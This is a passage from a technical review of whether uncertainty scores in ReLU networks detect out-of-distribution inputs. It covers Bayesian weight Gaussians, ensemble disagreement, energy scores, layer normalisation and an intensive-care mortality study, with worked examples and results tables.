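This diversity matters because it splits the networks' votes far from the data. Every network must place its boundary between the two moons, but beyond them nothing determines which way the boundary continues. The boundaries of different networks therefore fan out, and the networks disagree in the area between them. If two boundaries diverge by 10 degrees, the gap between them is about 1.7 units wide at a distance of 10, and ten times as wide at a distance of 100. With greater diversity, the networks vote unanimously in less of the plane. Along a straight path inside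 the fan, the score still settles at a constant value, but that value is high.

These plots don't show how high the scores were. Ulmer and Cinà give the colour scale for mutual information as 4 to 5, which is impossible for two classes, so either the scale is a misprint or they plotted something else. They report no detection results for this dataset and leave open how diversity relates to the final score.

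### A Gaussian over the weights keeps confidence below 1

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) had reached a more hopeful conclusion the year before, in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. The paper used Gaussian distributions, mostly from the Laplace approximation, which centres the Gaussian on the weights of a trained network. The Gaussian is wider in directions where changing the weights has less effect on the fit to the training data.

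Their theorems concern two classes, for which only the gap between the logits matters. With a Gaussian over the weights, the gap is also roughly Gaussian, with some mean $m$ and variance $v$. Averaging the softmax over this distribution has no exact formula, but a standard approximation gives

$$p \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

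A larger variance pulls the probability towards 0.5. In the final linear region, the gap is a slope times the distance plus a constant, so if the whole input is scaled by a factor $\delta$, the mean gap grows in proportion to $\delta$. The variance is an average of squares, so it grows with $\delta^2$, and the standard deviation grows with $\delta$. Because the mean and the standard deviation grow at the same rate, their effects on confidence cancel, and confidence settles at a constant.

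Kristiadi and colleagues showed that it is enough to put a Gaussian over the weights of the last layer. If that Gaussian has mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then

$$\lim_{\delta\to\infty} \text{confidence} \;\le\; \sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right),$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the variance in the direction in which the Gaussian is narrowest. Their bound for a Gaussian over all layers has the same form, with an extra factor for how strongly the slopes depend on the weights.

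The made-up network from the previous section had a logit gap of $1.5x$ for $x$ above 0.5. If the slope is instead uncertain, with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, then $m = 1.5x$ and $v = x^2$. At $x = 10$, the original network has a confidence of 0.9999997, but the Bayesian one has only 0.914. As $x$ grows, the Bayesian network's confidence approaches $\sigma(1.5/\sqrt{\pi/8}) = 0.916$. With a standard deviation of 0.2, however, the limit is 0.999994, which is so close to 1 that the difference has no practical effect.

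Confidence in this example only rises, from 0.78 at $x = 1$ towards 0.916, so the most distant inputs still get the highest confidence. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the confidence of networks without bias terms generally approaches its limit from below as inputs become more distant. This is part of their guarantee, since it means confidence never exceeds the limit. But a detector needs confidence to be lower on OOD inputs than on ID ones.

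Networks with bias terms can behave better because some of their hidden units may switch on only outside the training data. Those units output zero for every training input, so training does not constrain their last-layer weights, and the Gaussian keeps its initial width in those directions. Variance can then rise sharply when an input leaves the training region.

The user chooses the starting width, or prior variance. Kristiadi and colleagues show that widening it lowers confidence, but only up to a point, while shrinking it to zero gives the ordinary network. Too wide a prior also makes predictions uncertain on familiar inputs. They chose the width by optimising for both good predictions on held-out data and high uncertainty on images of random noise.

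### Both results hold at once

Each set of weights drawn from the Gaussian defines an ordinary ReLU network, so it saturates. In the example, the network's predicted probability of class A tends to 1 if its slope is positive and to 0 if its slope is negative. A Gaussian with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1 gives a positive slope 93.3% of the time. The exact limit of confidence is therefore 0.933, the vote share for class A in an infinitely large ensemble, which is slightly above the 0.916 from the approximation. Mutual information tends to 0.245.

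Confidence therefore converges to a fixed value, as in Theorem 1, and that value is below 1, as Kristiadi and colleagues proved. They scale the whole input, while Ulmer and Cinà scale a single feature, but the logit gap becomes linear in both cases. Ulmer and Cinà list the Bayesian result among the approaches that might solve the problem, rather than treating it as a contradiction.

Many implementations draw only a limited number of networks from the Gaussian. In the example, about a quarter of samples of 20 networks include none with a negative slope. The networks in such a sample all agree and all four scores go to zero, although the full distribution would have kept some disagreement.

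### How the Bayesian networks performed

To test the two-class theory, Kristiadi and colleagues built four datasets from pairs of classes that networks often confuse. The images came from MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in a hundred classes). For OOD inputs, they used random noise with pixel values multiplied by 100, far outside the range of any real image.

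The ordinary network's confidence gave AUROCs of 0.002 for MNIST, 0.015 for CIFAR-100, 0.113 for CIFAR-10 and 0.505 for SVHN. Three of the four rankings were almost completely reversed because the network was more confident on noise than on real images. A Gaussian over the last layer raised AUROC to at least 0.995 on three datasets and to 0.936 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, average confidence was 76% for real images and 51% for noise. The Gaussian also lowered confidence on familiar inputs, from 99.9% to 79% for MNIST digits.

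This is good evidence that the mechanism works far from the data, though the test was favourable to it. Kristiadi and colleagues had used random noise to choose the width of the Gaussian, and the OOD images were magnified noise of the same kind.

When all classes were used and the noise was multiplied by 2,000, the results varied more. The last-layer Gaussian had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CIFAR-100, but it failed on MNIST, with an AUROC of 0.096 and an average confidence of 99.9% on the noise. Kristiadi and colleagues write that all the Bayesian methods did well in this setting, but the last-layer Gaussian did not on MNIST. A more elaborate Gaussian over all layers reached 0.973 on MNIST, while a simpler one that ignores correlations between weights reached only 0.537.

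Improvements were small when the OOD inputs were real images with ordinary pixel values. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, the last-layer Gaussian raised AUROC from 0.958 to 0.964. Across all eight such pairs of datasets, the largest gain was less than 0.03. The theorem gives no reason to expect larger gains here, because it is about distances that these images never reach.

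### Infinitely many features bring confidence down to chance

The remaining overconfidence arises because the variance grows too slowly. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) remedies this by adding infinitely many ReLU features, spaced evenly along each input direction.

With one input, a feature that switches on at position $c$ outputs $x - c$ beyond that point. If its weight has mean zero and is uncertain, it contributes a variance proportional to $(x - c)^2$. A finite set of such features adds up to quadratic growth. But if new features keep switching on as $x$ increases, the total is

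$$s^2\int_0^x (x - c)^2\,dc = \frac{s^2x^3}{3},$$

where $s^2$ sets the overall scale. The mean logit still grows linearly, while the square root of the variance now grows like $x^{1.5}$. Their ratio shrinks like $1/\sqrt{x}$, and confidence falls to chance. The proof covers any number of classes $C$, each of which ends up with a probability of $1/C$. It relies on a linear approximation of the network and on a version of the softmax approximation above.

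The extra features require no training. They form a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, whose variance has a simple formula. The process adds almost no variance near the centre of the data and leaves the mean logits unchanged, so it can extend an existing Bayesian network without retraining.

The table continues the worked example. The last column adds a variance of $0.1x^3$, which corresponds to $s^2 = 0.3$.

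| $x$ | Single network | Gaussian over the slope | With infinitely many features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.818 | 0.781 | 0.778 |
| 2 | 0.953 | 0.867 | 0.854 |
| 5 | 0.9994 | 0.907 | 0.869 |
| 10 | 0.9999997 | 0.914 | 0.843 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.673 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.559 |

Theorem 1 does not cover the extended model, because an input that keeps passing new features never reaches a final linear region. The model's confidence still converges, but to the most uncertain value possible, where the votes of the networks drawn from the distribution are evenly divided.

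Kristiadi and colleagues tested this by multiplying the pixel values of ordinary test images by ever larger factors. The plain Bayesian network's confidence stayed above chance on all four datasets, most clearly on MNIST. The extended network's confidence fell to chance after a fairly small increase in the factor, and on the original images it was almost the same as the plain network's.

For real OOD images, they also placed features in the network's hidden layers, because an image can be close to the training data in its pixels but far from it in the hidden layers. The next table gives FPR@95 in percent, averaged over five OOD datasets (lower is better).

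| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 28.2 | 38.9 | 17.8 | 72.2 |
| Ensemble | 23.0 | 51.0 | 11.3 | 74.7 |
| Last-layer Gaussian | 24.8 | 29.8 | 15.7 | 69.5 |
| Infinite features | 3.9 | 29.6 | 13.8 | 65.8 |
| Infinite features, tuned on noise images | 3.6 | 24.2 | 9.6 | 63.0 |

The extension helped most on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it made almost no difference unless it was tuned on noise images, and that tuning made calibration on familiar data slightly worse. On CIFAR-100 even the best version had an error rate of 63%. Lowering confidence to chance far from the training data leaves much of the practical problem unsolved. The ensemble was not dependable either, as it did worse than a single network on both CIFAR datasets.

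### Disagreement on real images

Mutual information should be the best of the four scores for OOD detection if disagreement marks unfamiliar inputs. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, compared it with two other measures of epistemic uncertainty. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and used CIFAR-100 and images of scenery and house numbers as OOD data. With an ensemble of five networks, mutual information had AUROCs of 0.860, 0.856 and 0.872 respectively. With dropout, its AUROCs were between 0.829 and 0.837, and with a last-layer Laplace approximation, between 0.845 and 0.865.

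One rival measure responds only when the networks disagree about the most likely class. It did much worse, with AUROCs of 0.758 to 0.776 for the same ensemble. If all the networks were saturated, both measures would depend only on which class each network picked and should rank images similarly. The difference suggests that on ordinary photographs the networks are well short of the limit in Theorem 1, and that the exact probabilities still carry information.

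Results varied more with larger pretrained networks. With the Laplace approximation, a network trained on ImageNet had an AUROC of 0.994 on house numbers but 0.789 on ImageNet-O, a collection of images chosen because they fool classifiers. With dropout, the AUROC on ImageNet-O was 0.711. Hofman and colleagues warn that the ranking of the measures may depend on the kind of distribution shift.

Their comparison also leaves out single-network scores, so it does not show that disagreement is better than plain confidence. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, made that comparison for networks trained on ImageNet. On some OOD datasets, FPR@95 was 30–40% worse with an ensemble's mutual information than with a single network's entropy. They accept that ensembles detect OOD inputs better than single networks but explain this differently,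 saying that each network acts as a somewhat different detector and that averaging their scores cancels out some of their errors. Averaging scores designed for detection worked even better.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) also found that mutual information was clearly the worst score for Bayesian networks trained on small samples of CIFAR-10, while predictive entropy did better than the softmax entropy of an ordinary network. The suspected cause is the prior, a Gaussian chosen before training that treats all weights as independent.

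Some studies report the ratio of mutual information on OOD inputs to that on ID inputs. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) reports a ratio of 3.2 for an ordinary ensemble trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, and 3.4 for a singular value ensemble. These ratios are a poor guide to detection because the two groups can still overlap heavily. Toure and Stephens tested a five-member ensemble trained on adult intensive-care patients, with newborns as the OOD group. A variance score had the highest ratio, 2.72, and an AUROC of 0.750. Mutual information had a lower ratio, 2.32, but a marginally higher AUROC of 0.752, compared with 0.701 for confidence.

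### Larger models can disagree less

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that disagreement can shrink as models get larger. The simplest case is an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. For example, four networks, two certain of survival and two certain of death, have a mutual information of 0.69. If they are split into two pairs, each with one network of each kind, and each pair's average is treated as one model, both averages are 50/50 and the mutual information between the pairs is zero. The networks within each pair still disagree, but the score doesn't measure that disagreement. Kirsch proves that as the groups grow, their averages converge and the disagreement between them disappears.

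Kirsch demonstrated this with 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10, divided into groups ranging in size from one network to twelve. Mutual information on house numbers and AUROC both fell as the groups grew. The drop in AUROC was modest but, according to Kirsch, large enough to cancel the advantage over simple scores such as confidence.

A single wide network may do something similar internally by averaging over many units. To test this, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten small networks on MNIST and varied the networks' width. As width increased, the ensembles' mutual information fell on both digits and pictures of clothing, while accuracy stayed about the same. AUROC for telling clothing from digits rose slightly, because the scores can all shrink without detection getting worse as long as their ranking is preserved. Kirsch notes that Fellaji and Pennerath, who had observed the shrinkage earlier,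 found significantly worse detection for similar networks trained on CIFAR-10.

Kirsch also extracted ten different subnetworks from one wide MNIST network. Together they recovered most of the mutual information of a separately trained ensemble, which is consistent with hidden averaging but does not prove it. Their predictive entropy detected clothing less well than the original network's did, so recovering the disagreement did not improve detection in this test. If width has the same effect far outside the training data, all members of an ensemble should agree more often there as the networks grow, and the ensemble would behave more like a single network.

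## Whether a constant score means a failed detector

Ulmer and Cinà infer from constant scores that detection is unreliable, but that step needs more than their theorem provides. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Along a path that leads away from the data, the score converges to a fixed value.
2. That value lies among the scores of in-distribution (ID) inputs.
3. The out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs that a system receives in practice lie far out on such paths.
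4. The detector uses only this score.

The theorem supplies only a limited form of the first premise, because each path has its own limit, which need not match the score at the edge of the data. The made-up network with the logit gap of $1.5x$ shows both points. Suppose its familiar inputs are evenly spaced between $-2$ and 2. Its confidence is 0.953 at $x = 2$ and climbs towards 1 further to the right, which is higher than on any familiar input. To the left of $-0.5$, both logits are 0 and confidence stays at 0.5, as it does for familiar inputs between $-2$ and $-0.5$. The network therefore extends its level of certainty beyond the data only on the left.

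### A constant score can separate inputs well

Ulmer and Cinà expect a reliable detector's uncertainty to keep rising as inputs move away from the training data. But detecting those inputs with a threshold only requires their uncertainty to be higher than that of familiar inputs.

Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks behave this way. Each logit is a weighted sum of bumps, one centred on each training input, and a bump's height is $e^{-\gamma d^2}$ at a distance $d$ from its centre. Far from all the training inputs, every bump is close to zero, so all the logits are too, and each of the $K$ classes receives a probability close to $1/K$. The proof also gives the distance at which this happens. With $\gamma = 1$, two classes and a total difference of 10 between the classes' weights, every probability is within 0.01 of one half once the nearest training input is 2.5 units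 away. The score is then as constant as in a ReLU network, but it is the most uncertain score possible, so a threshold can separate these inputs from any familiar inputs on which the network is confident.

An ensemble of ReLU networks can also give a high score if its members' votes are split. Whether the second premise is true therefore depends on the model and the direction. In the made-up network, an input at $x = -10$ has the same confidence as 37.5% of the familiar inputs and lower confidence than the other 62.5%. With ties counted as half, AUROC is $0.625 + 0.1875 = 0.81$. FPR@95 is still 100%, because a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs has to accept a confidence of 0.5.

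### When the ranking is reversed

An input at $x = 10$ has a confidence of 0.9999997, and no familiar input exceeds 0.953. Every unfamiliar input has higher confidence than every familiar one, but the detector flags low confidence, so its AUROC is 0 rather than 0.5. The score still separates the two groups perfectly. A rule that flagged every confidence above 0.96 would catch all inputs beyond about $x = 2.1$ without flagging any familiar ones.

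This no longer works if the network is already saturated on familiar inputs. Suppose a share $s$ of familiar inputs and all distant ones receive a confidence of exactly 1 after rounding. The distant inputs tie with the saturated familiar inputs and rank below the rest in uncertainty, so AUROC is $s/2$. That is 0.30 if 60% of familiar inputs are saturated, and it reaches 0.5 only if all of them are. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) points out that such ties can give a classifier a positive AUROC even if its confidence is 100% on every OOD input. It therefore also defines a conservative AUROC that counts ties as failures, which here would be 0 for any $s$.

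Ties of this kind come from rounding, and rescaling the logits can break them. Suppose the familiar inputs of the made-up network lay between $x = 12$ and $x = 20$ and the unfamiliar ones beyond 50. In 32-bit arithmetic, all of them would have a confidence of exactly 1, and AUROC would be 0.5. Dividing the logits by ten would separate the two groups but give the unfamiliar inputs the higher confidence. They would have at least 0.9994, compared with 0.86 to 0.95 for the familiar ones, so AUROC would drop to 0. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, rescaled logits to measure how much ties harm detection on ordinary image benchmarks. Rescaling made no difference for networks trained from scratch and raised the average AUROC of pre-trained ones by only 0.3 percentage points.

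Nearly complete reversals do occur in experiments, as with Kristiadi and colleagues' magnified noise. Hein and colleagues produced them without large magnification. They took noise images and searched for the version on which the network was most confident, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The results for ordinarily trained networks were:

| Training data | Average confidence on familiar images | AUROC, noise | AUROC, noise adjusted for high confidence |
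|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.998 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.980 | 0.943 | 0.004 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.827 | 0.035 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.672 | 0.000 |

The adjusted images had an average confidence of 1.000 in all four cases, and FPR@95 was 100%. These images are a worst case because someone had to search for them.

The table also shows why reversing the score is a poor general remedy. For the MNIST network, it would raise AUROC on the adjusted noise from 0.031 to 0.969 but lower it on ordinary noise from 0.998 to 0.002. A detector could flag both unusually low and unusually high confidence, but only if confidence on familiar inputs is far enough below the maximum for higher values to stand out. Average confidence on familiar images is 0.751 for CIFAR-100, which leaves room for higher values, and 0.991 for MNIST, which leaves much less.

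Researchers can also easily choose a score's direction after seeing the results. *Bag of Coins* (2025) proposes a statistical test of a classifier's logits and reports that low p-values mark OOD inputs, because these tend to produce extremely peaked logits. The raw AUROC was below 0.5, so the paper reports one minus that number and calls this a standard correction. But it treats ID as the positive class with the higher expected score, so a raw AUROC below 0.5 means that the OOD inputs tended to have higher p-values, which contradicts the explanation given for the correction. The test does separate the two groups, but someone deploying it on new data would not know which end of the scale to flag.

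### How far out real inputs lie

Some real inputs do match the theorem's scenario. Creatinine, a common measure of kidney function, can be recorded in mg/dL or in micromoles per litre, and 1 mg/dL is about 88 micromoles per litre. If the training data are in mg/dL with a standard deviation of 1, a reading of 88 entered without conversion is about 87 standard deviations too high. Standardising the feature (subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation) sets no limit on new values, so the full error reaches the network.

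Such errors are also the easiest to catch without a model. Checking each value against the range in the training data would flag this one. Many systems instead clip extreme values, for example at five standard deviations. The limit of the network's score then doesn't matter, because no input goes beyond that point, but its confidence may already be very high there. In the made-up network it is 0.9994 at $x = 5$.

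Real shifts can also push features beyond their training range without any error. Ziomek and colleagues trained networks to predict a structural property of proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square angstroms, then tested them on larger proteins. The share of variance explained by a plain ReLU network fell from 0.58 on small proteins to 0.31 on large ones, while for networks with layer normalisation it fell only from about 0.60 to 0.50. The plain network's predictions also included more extreme values. The task was regression, so there was no confidence to measure, but the results show that even moderate extrapolation can visibly affect predictions.

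Many unfamiliar patients are not extreme in any single feature. A heart-surgery patient may have an unusual combination of values, each of which is common in the training data. Neither the theorem nor a range check covers this case.

Categorical features fail differently. Software usually represents a diagnosis code as a column that is 1 for patients with the diagnosis and 0 for everyone else. If no patient in the training data had the diagnosis, the column was always 0, so the training error did not depend on the weights attached to it. Those weights keep their random starting values, or shrink towards zero if the training method penalises large weights. The network's response to the new diagnosis then depends on these weights, and its confidence could rise or fall. Ulmer and Cinà note that limits cannot be taken for ordinal features either, such as a pain score from 1 to 10, and suggest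 that a theory for discrete features would have to compare the training and new distributions directly.

Hein and colleagues measured how far outside the valid range of pixel values the theorem starts to apply. For each network, they took 10,000 images of uniform random noise and multiplied each image by the smallest factor that gave a confidence of 99.9%. Most of the resulting images had pixel values above the maximum, so they clipped those values to the maximum. The third column below, calculated from the median factor, shows how much of a typical image this clipping turns to full brightness.

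| Training data | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Pixel values at the maximum after clipping | Clipped images with confidence above 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 33% | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 96% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 88% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 90% | 99.8% |

For the MNIST network, noise only slightly brighter than normal was enough to produce confident predictions. The other three networks needed pixel values far beyond what a camera file can contain. Clipping the values to the permitted range hardly reduced the share of confident predictions, so networks can be overconfident on strange images within that range. The theorem does not explain this overconfidence, because it describes what happens along a straight path and clipping moves the image off that path. The clipped image is mostly white with scattered darker dots.

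A second set of networks in the same experiment, which Hein and colleagues had trained to give low confidence on noise, supports this reading. The theorem also applies to these networks, and the reported median factor for CIFAR-100 was again 9.9. But after clipping, none of the CIFAR-100 images received a confidence above 95%, whereas 99.8% did with the ordinary network. Two networks can therefore reach high confidence at the same distance along the path and still differ sharply in their confidence on valid images.

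Pearce and colleagues object to the low-dimensional plots that usually illustrate the problem. In two dimensions, the most obvious way to create an outlier is to scale up a training point, which also scales up a ReLU network's features and so raises its confidence. They doubt that this carries over to images, text or audio, whose values are bounded, and ask whether a digit with brighter pixels should count as OOD at all. It should under the looser definition that Ulmer and Cinà use, but not for a detector meant to find new classes.

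Benchmark results on ordinary images are very different from the theoretical limit. In *RankOOD* (2025), plain softmax confidence from a network trained on CIFAR-100 has an average AUROC of 80.3% on two near OOD datasets and 77.8% on four far ones, with individual results between 76% and 82%. Confidence that was saturated on the OOD images would give an AUROC close to 0% if it were unsaturated on familiar images, and close to 50% if it were saturated on those too. The far datasets are slightly harder, which is evidence against the idea that confidence simply falls as images become less familiar. But "far" here refers to distance in meaning rather than in pixel values.

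### Scores that keep more of the network's output

Converting logits to probabilities discards their overall level. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps it. Their negative energy is

$$-E(x) = \ln \sum_{c} e^{z_c},$$

and the detector flags an input when this number is low. The logarithm of confidence equals the largest logit minus the negative energy, so two inputs can have almost the same confidence and quite different energies. In one example, a CIFAR-10 photograph and an image of a house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

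Energy does not level off as confidence does, but whether it helps far from the data depends on the values of the logits, not just the gap between them, which is all that determines the probabilities. The next table gives the negative energy of the made-up network for two sets of logits with the same gap, $1.5x$, and therefore the same probabilities.

| $x$ | Confidence | Negative energy, logits $(1.5x,\ 0)$ | Negative energy, logits $(0,\ -1.5x)$ |
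|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 1.7 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 3.0 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.9994 | 7.5 | 0.0006 |
| 10 | 0.9999997 | 15.0 | 0.0000003 |

With logits of $1.5x$ and 0, the negative energy is $\ln(1 + e^{1.5x})$, which rises from 1.7 at $x = 1$ to 15 at $x = 10$. The detector therefore ranks the distant input as more familiar, just as confidence does. Subtracting $1.5x$ from both logits reverses the ranking but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, depends only on the probabilities, so it has the same value for both versions.

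Liu and colleagues argue that energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs. Converting energy to a density requires dividing $e^{-E(x)}$ by its total over all possible inputs. In both versions of the example, $e^{-E(x)}$ is at least 1 everywhere, so over an unbounded range the total is infinite and no such density exists. The argument is stronger for bounded inputs, where the total is finite, but the loss still does not determine the overall level of the logits.

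In practice, energy lowered FPR@95 on all six OOD datasets that Liu and colleagues tested with a network trained on CIFAR-10, from an average of 51% to 33%. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on two of the datasets, from 88.5% to 85.2% on textures and from 91.9% to 91.0% on house numbers.

Hein and colleagues write that techniques operating on a classifier's output cannot identify the distant inputs in their theorem. This claim is too strong if the output includes the logits. At $x = 10$ the logit gap in the example is 15, while no familiar input has a gap above 3. A detector that flagged unusually large gaps would catch this input, even with rounding.

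A detector can instead use the network's internal features. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a model that predicts how single cells respond to interventions, relies on a theorem from an earlier model, NatPN. A ReLU network converts the input into features, and a second component estimates how dense the training data are around those features. Under the theorem, if the rows of the network's matrix $V$ are independent in every region and the density function has bounded derivatives, the estimated density approaches zero as almost any input is scaled up. This happens because the features grow linearly, which is also why softmax becomes certain. In the made-up network, the internal feature $h$ is at most 4 for familiar inputs but reaches 20 at $x = 10$, far outside the range of the training data. Unusually large features therefore produce high softmax confidence but low estimated density.

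Pearce and colleagues used a density score of this kind to estimate how much of the usual detection error comes from overconfident extrapolation. A confidence-based detector can flag an input only if it lies closer to a decision boundary than most training data do, whereas a density-based detector can flag any input outside the training clusters. The researchers trained networks on each of five image datasets and used the other four as OOD data. Predictive entropy had an average AUROC of 88.4%, and the density score had 92.6%. They attribute the 4.2-point difference to OOD images that landed in regions of high confidence. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points short of 100% to overlap, where OOD images had the same final-layer features as familiar ones and no score computed from those features could separate them.

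The balance varied with the training data. For a network trained on pictures of clothing, extrapolation accounted for 9.7 points of lost performance and overlap for 1.5, compared with 2.0 and 17.5 for CIFAR-100. For pre-trained networks adapted to five specialised datasets, such as satellite images and flowers, entropy already reached 99.5%, which left almost no error to explain. These estimates are rough. The share for extrapolation includes cases where familiar images were truly ambiguous and so rightly had low confidence, while a better density estimate would move some of the error from overlap to extrapolation. Even so, the mechanism behind the theorem seems to account for less than half of the failures on these benchmarks.

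Access to features also does not guarantee a better detector. A score called MDS measures how far an image's features are from the training clusters. In the *RankOOD* comparison, it averaged 58.7% on near OOD data and 69.4% on far data, well below plain confidence. An extended version of MDS reached 98.2% on handwritten digits but only 43.9% on CIFAR-10.

### GELU units, layer normalisation and transformers

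Ulmer and Cinà proved their results for ReLU networks, while most large models now use other components. A short argument answers the question they left open for the GELU. At any input $z$, a GELU differs from a ReLU by $|z|\,\Phi(-|z|)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and this difference never exceeds 0.17. Replacing every GELU in a trained network with a ReLU therefore changes each unit's output by a small, bounded amount. Later layers can amplify this change only by a factor that depends on their weights, so the logits of the two networks never differ by more than some constant. If the gap between the top logit and every other grows without limit in the ReLU version, it also does in the GELU version, and confidence approaches 1. The same holds for the Swish, or SiLU, whose difference from the ReLU stays below 0.28.

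Layer normalisation has a larger effect. Ziomek and colleagues studied infinitely wide networks trained to convergence with squared error. Without layer normalisation, some training sets make the expected output grow without limit, but a single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps it bounded for every training set and input. They extend this guarantee to GELU and Swish units. The bound is loose because, for a given training set, it scales with the number of examples. It also applies only to the output averaged over random starting weights.

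They also show that the guarantee depends on how training proceeds. Any one network with fixed weights has bounded outputs, but low training error does not limit the weights, so some normalised networks that fit the training data equally well have arbitrarily large outputs. Once a classifier separates its training classes, it can keep lowering its cross-entropy loss by enlarging its last-layer weights. Even bounded logits allow very high confidence, since with two classes a logit gap of 9.2 gives a confidence of 0.9999.

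The scores of a ReLU network with layer normalisation also converge. For example, a network's first layer might have three units that respond to blood pressure with weights 1, 0 and $-1$, followed by layer normalisation. As blood pressure grows, the unnormalised values become nearly proportional to these weights, and normalisation rescales them to about 1.22, 0 and $-1.22$. All other measurements lose their influence, so every patient with an extreme enough blood pressure receives practically the same prediction.

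This may be worse for detection than saturation is. An unnormalised network can be more confident than it is on any familiar input, and that excess is visible in its logits. A normalised network turns the extreme value into hidden values of ordinary size, so its confidence is more likely to lie among those of familiar patients. Rocha and colleagues make a similar point about regression, where a plausible constant raises less suspicion than a prediction that is visibly out of range.

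Rocha and colleagues also argue that transformers inherit the limits of ReLU-type networks because every transformer block contains a small one. But their own analysis attributes unlimited growth only to regression networks without normalisation, and transformers normally have normalisation in every block. Attention, which combines information from different positions, is not piecewise affine either, because it multiplies quantities that each depend on the input. The proof based on linear regions therefore does not carry over to transformers.

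The theorem also requires an input value that can grow without limit, and language models have none, because they read tokens from a fixed vocabulary and look up a stored list of numbers for each. An unfamiliar text is a new arrangement of known tokens, so it is more like the heart-surgery patient with individually normal measurements than the creatinine value in the wrong unit.

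## The evidence that the failure is systematic

Showing that uncertainty scores fail systematically requires more than a list of confident mistakes, because every detector misses some unfamiliar inputs. A systematic failure should follow from the classifier's design and recur when researchers change the dataset, the random seed or the score. It should get worse as inputs move further from the training data, and it should disappear in models that lack the mechanism causing it, such as detectors without a softmax or networks with bounded logits.

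The theorem applies to the design only when a feature grows without limit. The evidence for all other cases has to come from experiments, which must rule out other causes, because a detector also fails when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap or when the benchmark contains an error.

### Earlier tests of uncertainty under shift

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran a large-scale comparison of uncertainty methods on images, text and advertising records. The methods included plain networks, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks and several Bayesian methods. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, at five strengths each, and calibration got worse for every method as the distortion increased. Ensembles held up best on most of the data, and ensembles of five networks gave most of the benefit.

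Worse calibration does not imply failed detection, since confidence can still fall enough for a threshold to work.

The results on completely unfamiliar inputs were mixed. Networks trained on handwritten digits mostly made confident predictions on images from a different dataset, Not-MNIST. But with a classifier trained on newsgroup posts, most methods gave the highest entropy to unrelated sentences, less to posts from other newsgroups, and the least to familiar posts. That classifier was an LSTM, a recurrent network whose hidden outputs lie between −1 and 1, so its logits cannot grow without limit. This fits the theory, but the two experiments also used different data, so the comparison can't show whether the network or the data caused the difference.

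Ulmer and colleagues thought artificial distortions were too weak a test for medicine. They also pointed out that a model can stay fairly accurate under a shift it can't detect.

### The 2020 hospital study

Their own study used two collections of intensive-care records. MIMIC-III comes from one hospital in Boston, and 13.2% of its 21,139 selected stays ended in death. eICU comes from many hospitals across the United States, and 12.5% of its 38,072 selected stays ended in death. The models used the first 48 hours of data to predict whether a patient would die in hospital.

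Ulmer and colleagues kept 14 measurements that both collections contain, such as heart rate, body temperature and blood pH. For each measurement, they calculated six statistics, including the average, the extremes and the number of readings. They calculated each statistic over seven periods: the whole record and its first and last 10%, 25% and 50%. This gives 14 × 6 × 7 = 588 features.

The table lists the classifiers and how well they predicted mortality. AUROC here is the chance that a patient who died received a higher predicted risk than one who survived.

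| Model | MIMIC-III | eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.835 | 0.823 |
| Single network | 0.847 | 0.842 |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 0.847 | 0.844 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.849 | 0.844 |
| Ensemble | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| Bootstrapped ensemble | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| Anchored ensemble | 0.837 | 0.832 |
| Bayes-by-Backprop | 0.628 | 0.611 |

Each member of the bootstrapped ensemble learns from a different sample of the patients. Bayes-by-Backprop learns a probability distribution for every weight. It was far worse at the task than the other models, even after an extensive search for better settings, and its results varied a lot between runs.

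The study also included two density models, which are trained on patient records without data on who died. An autoencoder compresses each record and then reconstructs it, and a large reconstruction error marks the record as unusual. Probabilistic principal component analysis (PCA) fits a simple probability distribution to the records and flags any record with a low probability under it.

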